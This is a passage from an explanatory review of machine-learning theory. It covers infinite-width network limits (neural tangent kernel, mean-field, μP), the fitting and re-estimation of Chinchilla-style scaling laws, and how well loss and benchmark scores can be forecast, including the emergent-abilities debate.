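The sum also follows a bell curve if the weights do, and for other weights it is close to one, by the central limit theorem. The same argument applied to two inputs at once gives the covariance of their outputs. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs of a random network at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, which mathematicians call a Gaussian process. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2024) proves this for the outputs and their derivatives with respect to the input.

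*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) shows that, for a finite network, the largest gap between the true cumulative distribution of an output and that of a bell curve is at most a constant times √(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L), where n₁ to n_L are the widths of the L hidden layers (those between input and output). Experiments agree with the limit. *Wide Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2023) reports a largest gap of 0.0056 in a sample of 10,000 random networks, while 10,000 draws from a perfect bell curve would typically show a gap of about 0.008.

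Such agreement is evidence only about the bulk of the distribution, because a gap of half a percentage point is small relative to a probability of 30% but much larger than a probability of one in a million.

### Training with frozen features

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that an infinitely wide network also behaves simply during training, provided its output layer follows the same 1/√n rule.

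The derivation starts by treating the network as linear in its weights θ near their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at the start. The output can still be a complicated function of x. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors over training examples xᵢ with targets yᵢ. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate

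dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

Multiplying by ∇f(x) gives the rate of change of the output at any input x, including inputs outside the training set:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The equation no longer contains the weights, so if K is fixed, the vector of training errors e obeys e(t) = exp(−Kt) e(0).

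A network with one hidden layer shows why K stays fixed. Its output is 1/√n times a sum over n neurons. If every neuron shifts by δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about √n × δ, so changing the output by 1 takes a shift of only about 1/√n per neuron. With ten thousand neurons, that is 1%. K is an average over neurons, so it also changes by only about 1%. For the same reason, K is nearly the same for every random draw of the initial weights, just as the pressure of a gas is nearly the same for every random arrangement of its molecules.

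#### A two-point example

Suppose a network has two training inputs, with K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 1 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0.5. Its outputs start at zero, and the targets are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The matrix K has eigenvalues 1.5 (for the sum of the two errors) and 0.5 (for their difference), so

f(x₁) = 1 − ½(e^(−1.5t) + e^(−0.5t)) and f(x₂) = ½(e^(−0.5t) − e^(−1.5t)).

The second output starts out correct, but training on x₁ raises it to 0.19 at t ≈ 1.1 before it returns to zero. The sum of the errors shrinks three times as fast as their difference. In general, components of the error with larger eigenvalues decay faster. Jacot and colleagues give this as a reason for stopping training early, when the network has learned the main patterns in the data but not yet the noise.

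The theory also predicts the output at an input x that was not in the training data. If K(x, x₁) = 0.8 and K(x, x₂) = 0.6, then after training the output at x is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 2/3. The factors 4/3 and −2/3 solve the two linear equations that set both training outputs to their correct values.

The starting outputs in the example were zero, but a real network in this limit starts from a random function, and training removes only the part that the training data can affect. If only the last layer learns, K equals the covariance of the starting outputs, and the prediction at x varies across seeds with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Adding neurons doesn't reduce this spread, which persists at infinite width even though the kernel is self-averaging.

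#### Expected test error

Most work on this limit therefore predicts averages. Theorists can use the kernel, the number of training examples and the statistics of the inputs to calculate the expected error on new data for any target function. Simon and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which such predictions closely match the measured errors of real networks. The same mathematics reproduces double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. It may also apply to fine-tuning language models, which some recent experiments suggest is nearly linear in the weights.

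The theory often overestimates how much data a network needs to learn from scratch. A neuron whose weights change by a vanishing amount keeps responding to the same things as before training, so the network only learns how to combine its initial random features. Theorists call this "lazy" training.

### Neurons that move

If the output layer divides the sum by n instead of √n, shifting every neuron by δ changes the output by only about δ. To change the output by an amount of order 1, each neuron must then also change by an amount of order 1, however wide the network is. Several groups worked out this second limit around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer.

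Let θⱼ stand for all the weights of neuron j, and φ(θⱼ; x) for its contribution to the output, which is f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(θⱼ; x). If we scale the learning rate up by n, gradient descent moves each neuron according to

dθⱼ/dt = −∇V(θⱼ), where V(θ) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(θ; xᵢ).

A neuron is thus like a particle rolling downhill on a landscape V. The other neurons affect it only through their combined output f, which shapes the landscape. For large n we can replace the list of neurons by their density ρ(θ), which flows like a fluid:

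∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ∇V), with f(x) = ∫ φ(θ; x) ρ(θ) dθ.

Physicists call this a mean-field equation and use similar ones for plasmas, in which each charged particle responds to the combined field of all the others. The equation contains no randomness once training starts, and in the limit every seed starts with the same density and an output of zero. All seeds should therefore produce the same function after any fixed training time.

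| | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor of the output sum | √n | n |
| Output before training | Random | Zero |
| Change in each neuron | About 1/√n | About 1 |
| Object the theory follows | A fixed kernel | A moving density of neurons |
| Prediction at a new input | Varies with the seed | Same for all seeds |

Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that the scale of the output also has this effect in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce a version of the experiment in which a network of 200 neurons is trained to imitate one with only three. When the output is multiplied by a small number, the neurons grow and cluster around the directions of the three target neurons. When the multiplier is 300 times larger, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. Simon and colleagues compare the large-multiplier case to a metal that bends and springs back,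 and the small-multiplier case to one that bends permanently because its internal structure has changed.

Learning features can greatly reduce the data a network needs. Theorists have proved that when the target depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input, networks able to find those directions need fewer examples than any method with a fixed kernel.

#### Learning rates that carry over

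The second limit has also produced this theory's most useful result for engineers. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the limit to networks of any depth in 2021. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ × (width)^c for the learning rate, and asked which powers let an infinitely wide network train without diverging or stalling. All such powers lead to either frozen or evolving features. The choice that gives evolving features is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

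Under μP the best η₀ should be nearly the same at every large width, just as water boils at the same temperature in a cup and a tank. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tested this by training transformers (the type of network behind most language models) of various widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling, but hardly changed under μP. A developer can therefore search for a good learning rate on a small, cheap model and use it for a large one.

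The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well. It guarantees that the best learning rate settles as width grows, but developers need it to settle at modest widths that are practical to train. Studies from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the best rate depends largely on a few statistics of the network, which settle quickly under μP.

### Depth against width

No real network is infinitely wide, so theorists calculate corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. They often express these corrections through cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution. The first two are the mean and the variance, and the rest measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. Hanin proves that in a random network with a fixed number of layers, the odd cumulants vanish and the k-th cumulant, for even k, shrinks as n^(1−k/2). Hanin also finds that the fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants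 grow with the depth L as L^(k/2−1). Together, these effects give (L/n)^(k/2−1), so the ratio of depth to width determines how accurate the infinite-width theory is.

For ReLU networks with C = 2, we can calculate this directly. Given the previous layer, the output follows an exact bell curve, but its variance is random. Each hidden layer multiplies this variance by 2/n times the sum of the squares of n ReLU values, a factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the mean of the squared variance is (1 + 5/n)^L. The excess kurtosis, which is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance, is therefore 3[(1 + 5/n)^L − 1], or about 15L/n when L/n is small.

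| Hidden layers | Width | Depth/width | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 390 |

A random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons is very different from a Gaussian process. The strength of the signal reaching each layer is random, and all the neurons in the layer share it, so this randomness doesn't average out within the layer. Averaging would fail in a gas for the same reason if every pair of its parts were correlated.

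Even in the first row, the tail is far from that of a bell curve. If the logarithm of the random variance roughly follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation here, an output more than five standard deviations above the mean is about ten times as likely as the infinite-width theory predicts. Higher cumulants matter more further into the tail, which is why researchers who try to estimate rare outputs have started using these expansions.

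In networks that follow the 1/√n rule throughout, features can change during training only because the width is finite. Hanin notes that depth amplifies this change too. Feature learning is therefore missing from the simple theory and appears only in the correction for finite width.

### Where the comparison with gases holds

Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it, and that it would be refuted by evidence that finite size has a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way.

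A gas has only one obvious limit, in which the number of molecules and the volume grow together. A network has a width, a depth, a number of training examples and a number of training steps, and the result can depend on which grows fastest. The theories above mostly fix the amount of data and let the width grow, but developers train models whose widths are far smaller than the number of training examples. An infinitely wide network can also fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so it can't show how loss depends on model size. Newer work lets data and width grow together at a fixed ratio, much as Gardner did with the numbers of patterns and inputs.

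The data are a bigger difficulty, because text and images have structure at every scale, whereas the molecules of a gas are all alike and Gardner's patterns were pure noise. *Neural Tangent Kernel* and the mean-field equation allow any training set, but we need the statistics of the inputs to calculate a number from them. Theorists are still adding structure to the simplest cases, as *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (2026) does for Gardner's single neuron.

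Researchers moved quickly beyond the two basic limits in 2025 and 2026, but one simplified model at a time. Several groups found exactly how networks with one hidden layer behave at large size when their neurons square their input, including how training proceeds and what scaling laws they follow. Others solved simple models of attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, or extended the mean-field approach to recurrent networks and to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Researchers studying very deep networks with skip connections, which let the signal bypass each layer, found two stable limits, one that scales each layer's contribution by 1/L and one that scales it by 1/√L. Transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues conclude that there is still no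 unified theory of networks that learn features.

#### One network, many inputs

Most of these theories fix the inputs and average over the random weights, whereas a user has one fixed network and many inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calls this distinction critical and develops algorithms that start from the weights of one particular network. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers.) Theorists know much less about fixed networks. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) conjectures, but does not prove, that the output of a fixed, deep random network follows a bell curve over random inputs when width and input size grow together.

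In *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, Winer and Hanin (2025) reversed Gardner's approach. They fixed the weights, as physicists fix the atoms of a spin glass, and asked which inputs give unusually large negative outputs. They treated the output as an energy and used the replica trick to calculate how much of the input space lies at each energy. The results agreed well with simulations of networks a few hundred neurons wide. The annealed shortcut was "not even close", even for the simplest networks they studied.

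Winer and Hanin found that the most extreme outputs of a network of width n are usually about √n times larger than typical ones. For a width of 10,000, that is a factor of about a hundred. If outputs followed a bell curve that far out, a random input would produce one this large with a probability of around e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Nearly every network of this kind has such an input, but random testing would never find it. Where the extreme inputs lie depends on the nonlinear function. With ReLU they are close together in one region, and with a sine function they seem to form several separate clusters, as the low-energy states of a spin glass do. All these networks are untrained, and Winer and Hanin hope to extend the method to trained ones, whose weights are no longer independent.

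## How predictable is the average error of a large model?

Nobody can yet calculate the loss of a real language model from a theory of wide networks. Developers instead predict it with scaling laws, formulas they fit to the losses of small models and extend to large ones.

### A formula with five constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion weights, and described their final losses with one formula:

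L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters on the right are constants that the researchers fitted to the measurements. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss that would remain even after perfect training, because the model has only N weights. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The sum of these last two terms is the reducible loss.

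The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats,

which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token. Hoffmann and colleagues built a model of this size, Chinchilla, to test their advice on how to spend a computing budget. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same amount of computation for 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 1.99 for Gopher, and it would give 1.94 for even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

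The constants proved less reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph, then refitted the formula.

| | Original, 2022 | Re-estimate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
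| Reducible part of that loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Best number of training tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

Rounding was part of the problem. The original fit had β = 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the original researchers later confirmed. Stopping early made the uncertainty look so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

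The predicted loss for Chinchilla hardly changed, because a higher floor E can offset a data term that shrinks faster. But the reducible part of the loss fell by more than a third, which matters for estimating how much further improvement is possible. Even the new value of B has a standard error of about 1,300.

Researchers are still working on how to fit these formulas. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts from 4,500 different guesses and keeps the best result. A popular shortcut fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in this method. A parabola is symmetric, while the true curve is lopsided unless α equals β.

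The formula's shape is also only approximate. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the formula makes systematic errors at the edges of the tested range because it adds separate terms for size and data, which interact. The formula also predicts an infinite loss for a model with no training data, although a model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 possible tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats.

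### Forecasts before the run

Corinna Cortes and colleagues studied how models improve with more data as early as 1993, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Joel Hestness and colleagues stated the general claim in the title of their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues then found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), that the loss of language models follows power laws over many orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute is about 0.054, which means that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 12%.

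Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. One law predicted the loss from the amount of compute, and another predicted the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of data. Their recipe for efficient training increased the data so slowly that, far beyond the models they had tested, the loss predicted from compute would fall below that minimum.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this partly explained the difference. In 2024, however, Tomer Porian and colleagues found that carefully lowering the learning rate was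 not essential. They closed the gap by correcting how the compute of the network's last layer was counted, how long the learning rate took to rise at the start of a run, and how the optimiser's settings changed with model size. Kaplan and colleagues' curves had been smooth and fitted well despite these problems, so the fit had not revealed them.

Whether a fit includes the floor E also affects the exponent. In a survey of the literature, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies without a floor report a compute exponent near 0.05. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes a floor, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.154, so ten thousand times as much compute cuts it to about a quarter.

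According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final average loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run. OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which was not in the training data, and reports that the prediction was accurate.

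In May 2026, Will Held of Open Athena described how scaling laws had predicted the losses of a family of language models called Delphi. The developers registered their forecast for the largest model in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, that model has 25 billion weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens, and the forecast, made with 300 times less compute than the run itself, was within 0.2% of its final loss. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, which are only a rough guide to another family of models, 300 times more compute lowers the loss by about 0.4 nats. An error of 0.2% is about 0.004 nats, or 1% of that reduction.

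### One curve for many sizes

These forecasts are for the end of training. As *Universal scaling law* (2026) points out, the usual laws don't give the loss earlier in training for a model size that nobody has trained. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 10 million to 80 million weights on images and records of chess games, both encoded as tokens. When they divided the reducible loss at each point by its value at the end of the same run, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed, the curves for all the sizes collapsed onto one.

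The formula for the loss explains most of this. Suppose that, in suitable units, a model with p weights has a reducible loss of t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) after t tokens. When a fixed compute budget is split optimally between size and data, moving a little compute from one to the other leaves the final loss unchanged, so μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν) at the end of the run. The ratio of the two final terms is therefore the same for every model size, and size cancels out of the rescaled curve. If μ and ν are both 1/3, the curve is (x^(−1/3) + 1)/2, where x is the fraction of training completed. After an eighth of its training, every model trained this way has 1.5 times its final reducible loss.

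The curves matched most closely when the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run. For much of the final phase, as the rate fell, the rescaled curves for different model sizes differed less than the original curves for a single size differed between seeds. If a run's loss is higher than average by chance late in training, it usually stays higher to the end, so dividing the curve by its own final loss removes most of the deviation. Each step also adds less noise as the learning rate falls.

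The collapse depends on a good training recipe. When Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with the same learning rate for all widths in another type of network, the curves no longer coincided, even for small models whose final losses were virtually identical. They suggest using the collapse to test whether a developer is scaling up a model correctly, but they have not yet shown that this works for large models.

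### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has less settled laws, partly because developers usually track a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves after RL with compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. They found this fit more stable than a power law. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that their study took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run, and the test problems come from the same source as the training problems.

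Other researchers use a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both formulas fit the measured range with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formulas' forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the measured compute in mathematics, and varied more in coding and planning.

Someone with data only from the middle of an S-curve can't tell which forecast to believe, because a straight line can fit the same data well. Suppose, as a made-up example, that R₀ is 30%, A is 70% and B is 1. At half, one and two times C_mid, the S-curve gives 43%, 50% and 57%, and a straight line against log C passes through all three points. At four times C_mid, the two formulas still nearly agree, at 62% and 63%. At sixteen times, the S-curve gives 68% and the line gives 77%, which is above the 70% ceiling.

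*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that longer forecasts, over up to a hundredfold increase in compute, were accurate in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, were much more predictable than the average score per game. In Craftax, overall performance followed a scaling law, but the best model size did not always rise with compute.

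### Smooth averages of abrupt changes

Smooth laws for the average loss seem at odds with reports that models acquire some abilities suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed how both can be true. They assume that a model learns separate skills, each either fully or not at all, and that the most frequently useful skills come first. Each token calls for one skill, and the share of tokens that need skill number k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If a token has loss b before the model learns its skill and a afterwards, the average loss after n skills is

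L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens whose skill is still missing).

For large n, the missing share is proportional to n^(−α), so the loss is a power law plus a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss above that constant falls as N^(−α).

Suppose a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens requires skill k, so half require the first skill, a sixth the second and a twelfth the third. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the share of tokens that require a skill it lacks is exactly 1/(n + 1). If the loss is 3 nats without the right skill and 1 nat with it, the average loss is 1 + 2/(n + 1) nats.

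| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in the average from the next skill | Fall on tokens that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.018 | 2 |
| 99 | 1.02 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 999 | 1.002 | 0.000002 | 2 |

The model learns every skill abruptly, but after the first few, the jumps are invisible in a plot of the average error. The curve also doesn't indicate which skill the model will learn next.

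Michaud and colleagues reproduced this in a network with 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether an odd or even number of three particular bits were ones, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a power law. Language models fit this pattern less well. In the Pythia family, the average loss of the six smallest models tested fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh model didn't fit the trend. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes, so predicting each of those would have to depend on several skills. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

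In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in more than a hundred training runs of models with up to 6 billion weights. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a fixed set of texts. Most of the improvement on a token came in a limited period, at a similar time in runs with different seeds. The number of tokens learned at each stage of training followed a power law. Combining this distribution with one shared shape for the steps reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell.

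This reconstruction explains a run's loss curve but doesn't forecast it, because it uses learning times measured in that same run. An intervention gives stronger evidence that the steps matter. Giving more weight to texts with many tokens about to be learned made the loss on new text fall 11% faster.

The model of separate skills is less accurate about training time. If skills that come up more rarely take longer to learn, the exponent for training steps should be α/(α + 1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model usually underestimates this exponent, although it predicts the exponent for model size accurately.

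### Where the exponents come from

In the skills model, α comes from the frequencies of the skills, which nobody can measure directly. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead predicted an exponent from measurable properties of text, with no adjustable constants. They consider training limited by data rather than by model size or compute.

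The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β), where β is now a property of the text. In a sample of P tokens, the measured correlation has random noise of about 1/√P. The model can therefore use context only up to the distance at which the correlation falls to the level of this noise, and that distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ). The reducible loss therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), provided that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well.

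For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Ten times as much data should therefore cut the reducible loss by 35% on the stories and 28% on the articles. Transformers of two designs matched the predictions well. But the researchers needed trained networks to measure γ, so this is not quite a forecast from the text alone. The usable context in their tests was only a few tens of tokens, while large models can take in more than 100,000.

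Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. They attribute a 1/3 exponent for training time to softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. They also argue that the loss has one term proportional to 1/width, because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and another proportional to 1/depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. For models with a fixed ratio of depth to width, the number of weights, N, grows as the cube of the width, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If compute, C, is split optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

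That is close to the 0.154 from the Chinchilla formula, and the original and re-estimated data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore present their idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. It may be compatible with Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 for two kinds of text, because the two theories cover different conditions. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by the amount of data, while Liu and Gore study models trained on fresh text at every step and limited by training time. Measuring the exponents for several very different kinds of text under Liu and Gore's conditions would directly test whether they are universal.

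### Boyle's law before molecules

Boyle published his law in 1662, and Daniel Bernoulli derived it from moving particles in 1738. Until then, people could use the law to predict how far air would compress but couldn't explain it or work out where it would fail. Developers are in a similar position with scaling laws, except that Boyle's exponent is the same for all ordinary gases. If Liu and Gore are right, scaling exponents are similarly general, and only the coefficients vary.

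For now, developers refit the whole formula when they change the training recipe or the mix of data. In 2024, Xiao Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek found that the best number of training tokens per weight was lower when the data was better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental regimes.

The forecasts are also for an average over ordinary text, and some tokens contribute far more to that average than others. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common in the Pythia models, but that most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, meaning the model had given them a probability of about 0.1% to 3%. A rare kind of text barely affects the average, even if the model predicts it very badly. Cagnetta and colleagues have derived how the average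 loss falls with more data, but not how the loss varies from one text to another. For gases, physicists eventually derived the full distribution of molecular speeds as well as the pressure.

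## How predictable are benchmark scores?

Most people who use a language model care more about whether it can write a working program or answer a medical question than about its loss. Developers usually measure these abilities with benchmarks. To forecast a large model's benchmark score before training it, they typically first use a scaling law to predict its loss from the planned compute. They then convert that loss into a score using a second curve, fitted to the losses and scores of smaller models.

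### From loss to score

The second step has some support. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, even if they differed in size or in how much text they were trained on. In the best cases, plotting the score against a simple function of the loss, such as its exponential, gives a straight line.

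Predicting benchmark scores is still much less reliable than predicting average loss. A benchmark tests only a few kinds of text, and rare kinds barely affect the average loss. A model could therefore, with no visible change in its scaling curve, start to pass a chemistry test that it used to fail.

Scoring also discards information. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%, and the three wrong answers 25%, 25% and 20%, so it picks the right one. A larger model gives the right answer 35% but one wrong answer 40%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.05 nats instead of 1.20, but it gets the question wrong.

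Scores also have a floor, which is the score a model would get by guessing. Small models often score near this floor, and those scores contain almost no information about how larger models will do.

### A ten-token answer

Many benchmarks use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰. In a made-up example, the error per token, 1 − p, follows a smooth power law, halving with every tenfold increase in compute.

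| Compute | Error per token | Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% |

Consider a series of four models, each ten times the scale of the last. On a test of a hundred questions, the first two would probably get zero or one right, and a developer might conclude that models of this kind can't do the task. The fourth model scores 35%, although nothing inside the models has changed abruptly.

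The logarithm of the exact-match score is ten times the logarithm of p, so someone who could measure the tiny early scores accurately could forecast the later ones. But measuring a success rate of one in ten million takes tens of millions of attempts.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI used logarithms in this way in 2023. Besides GPT-4's loss, it forecast the model's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. GPT-4's technical report gives the formula

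−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k).

The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded its forecast before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

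The same report describes a trend that reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, turned up a task called Hindsight Neglect. Each question describes a gamble and its outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take it. Someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision, even if they win. Before GPT-4, larger models more often based their answers on the outcome. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do poorly, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

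### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues had raised the general problem in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of examples. In the GPT-3 family, scores on simple arithmetic stayed near zero until the models reached 13 billion weights, then jumped. Wei and colleagues knew that scoring by exact match can make steady progress look like a jump, but they thought this could not be the whole explanation because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer right.

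Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these apparent jumps came from the choice of metric. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give no credit for a near miss, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. The jumps on multiple-choice tasks also disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created apparent emergence in small image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

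One answer to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the harsh metric is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Another is that a smooth metric chosen after the large model's results are in isn't a forecast. There is also evidence that some jumps are real. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, and that smoother metrics don't remove the effect. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study that calls certain breakthroughs "stubbornly emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues had made their claim about published examples and had not denied that real jumps could happen.

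A smooth metric helps forecast a benchmark score only if the forecaster can convert it back into that score. In the ten-token example, this means raising the metric to the tenth power. The conversion is harder for multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and a larger group found in 2024 that the forecaster must also predict how much probability the model will assign to each wrong answer.

### How many tasks follow a clean trend?

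Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed data that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 as evidence that scores can be predicted from loss. The data covered 46 tasks and models with up to about 7 billion weights. When Lourie and colleagues plotted each task separately, they found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregularity: scores that fell as the loss improved, scores that changed direction, scores too noisy to fit, scores with no trend, and scores that jumped suddenly.

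Even the clean trends depended on choices that seem harmless, such as which text is used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training collection looked better than another when this text was ordinary web pages, but worse when it was computer code.

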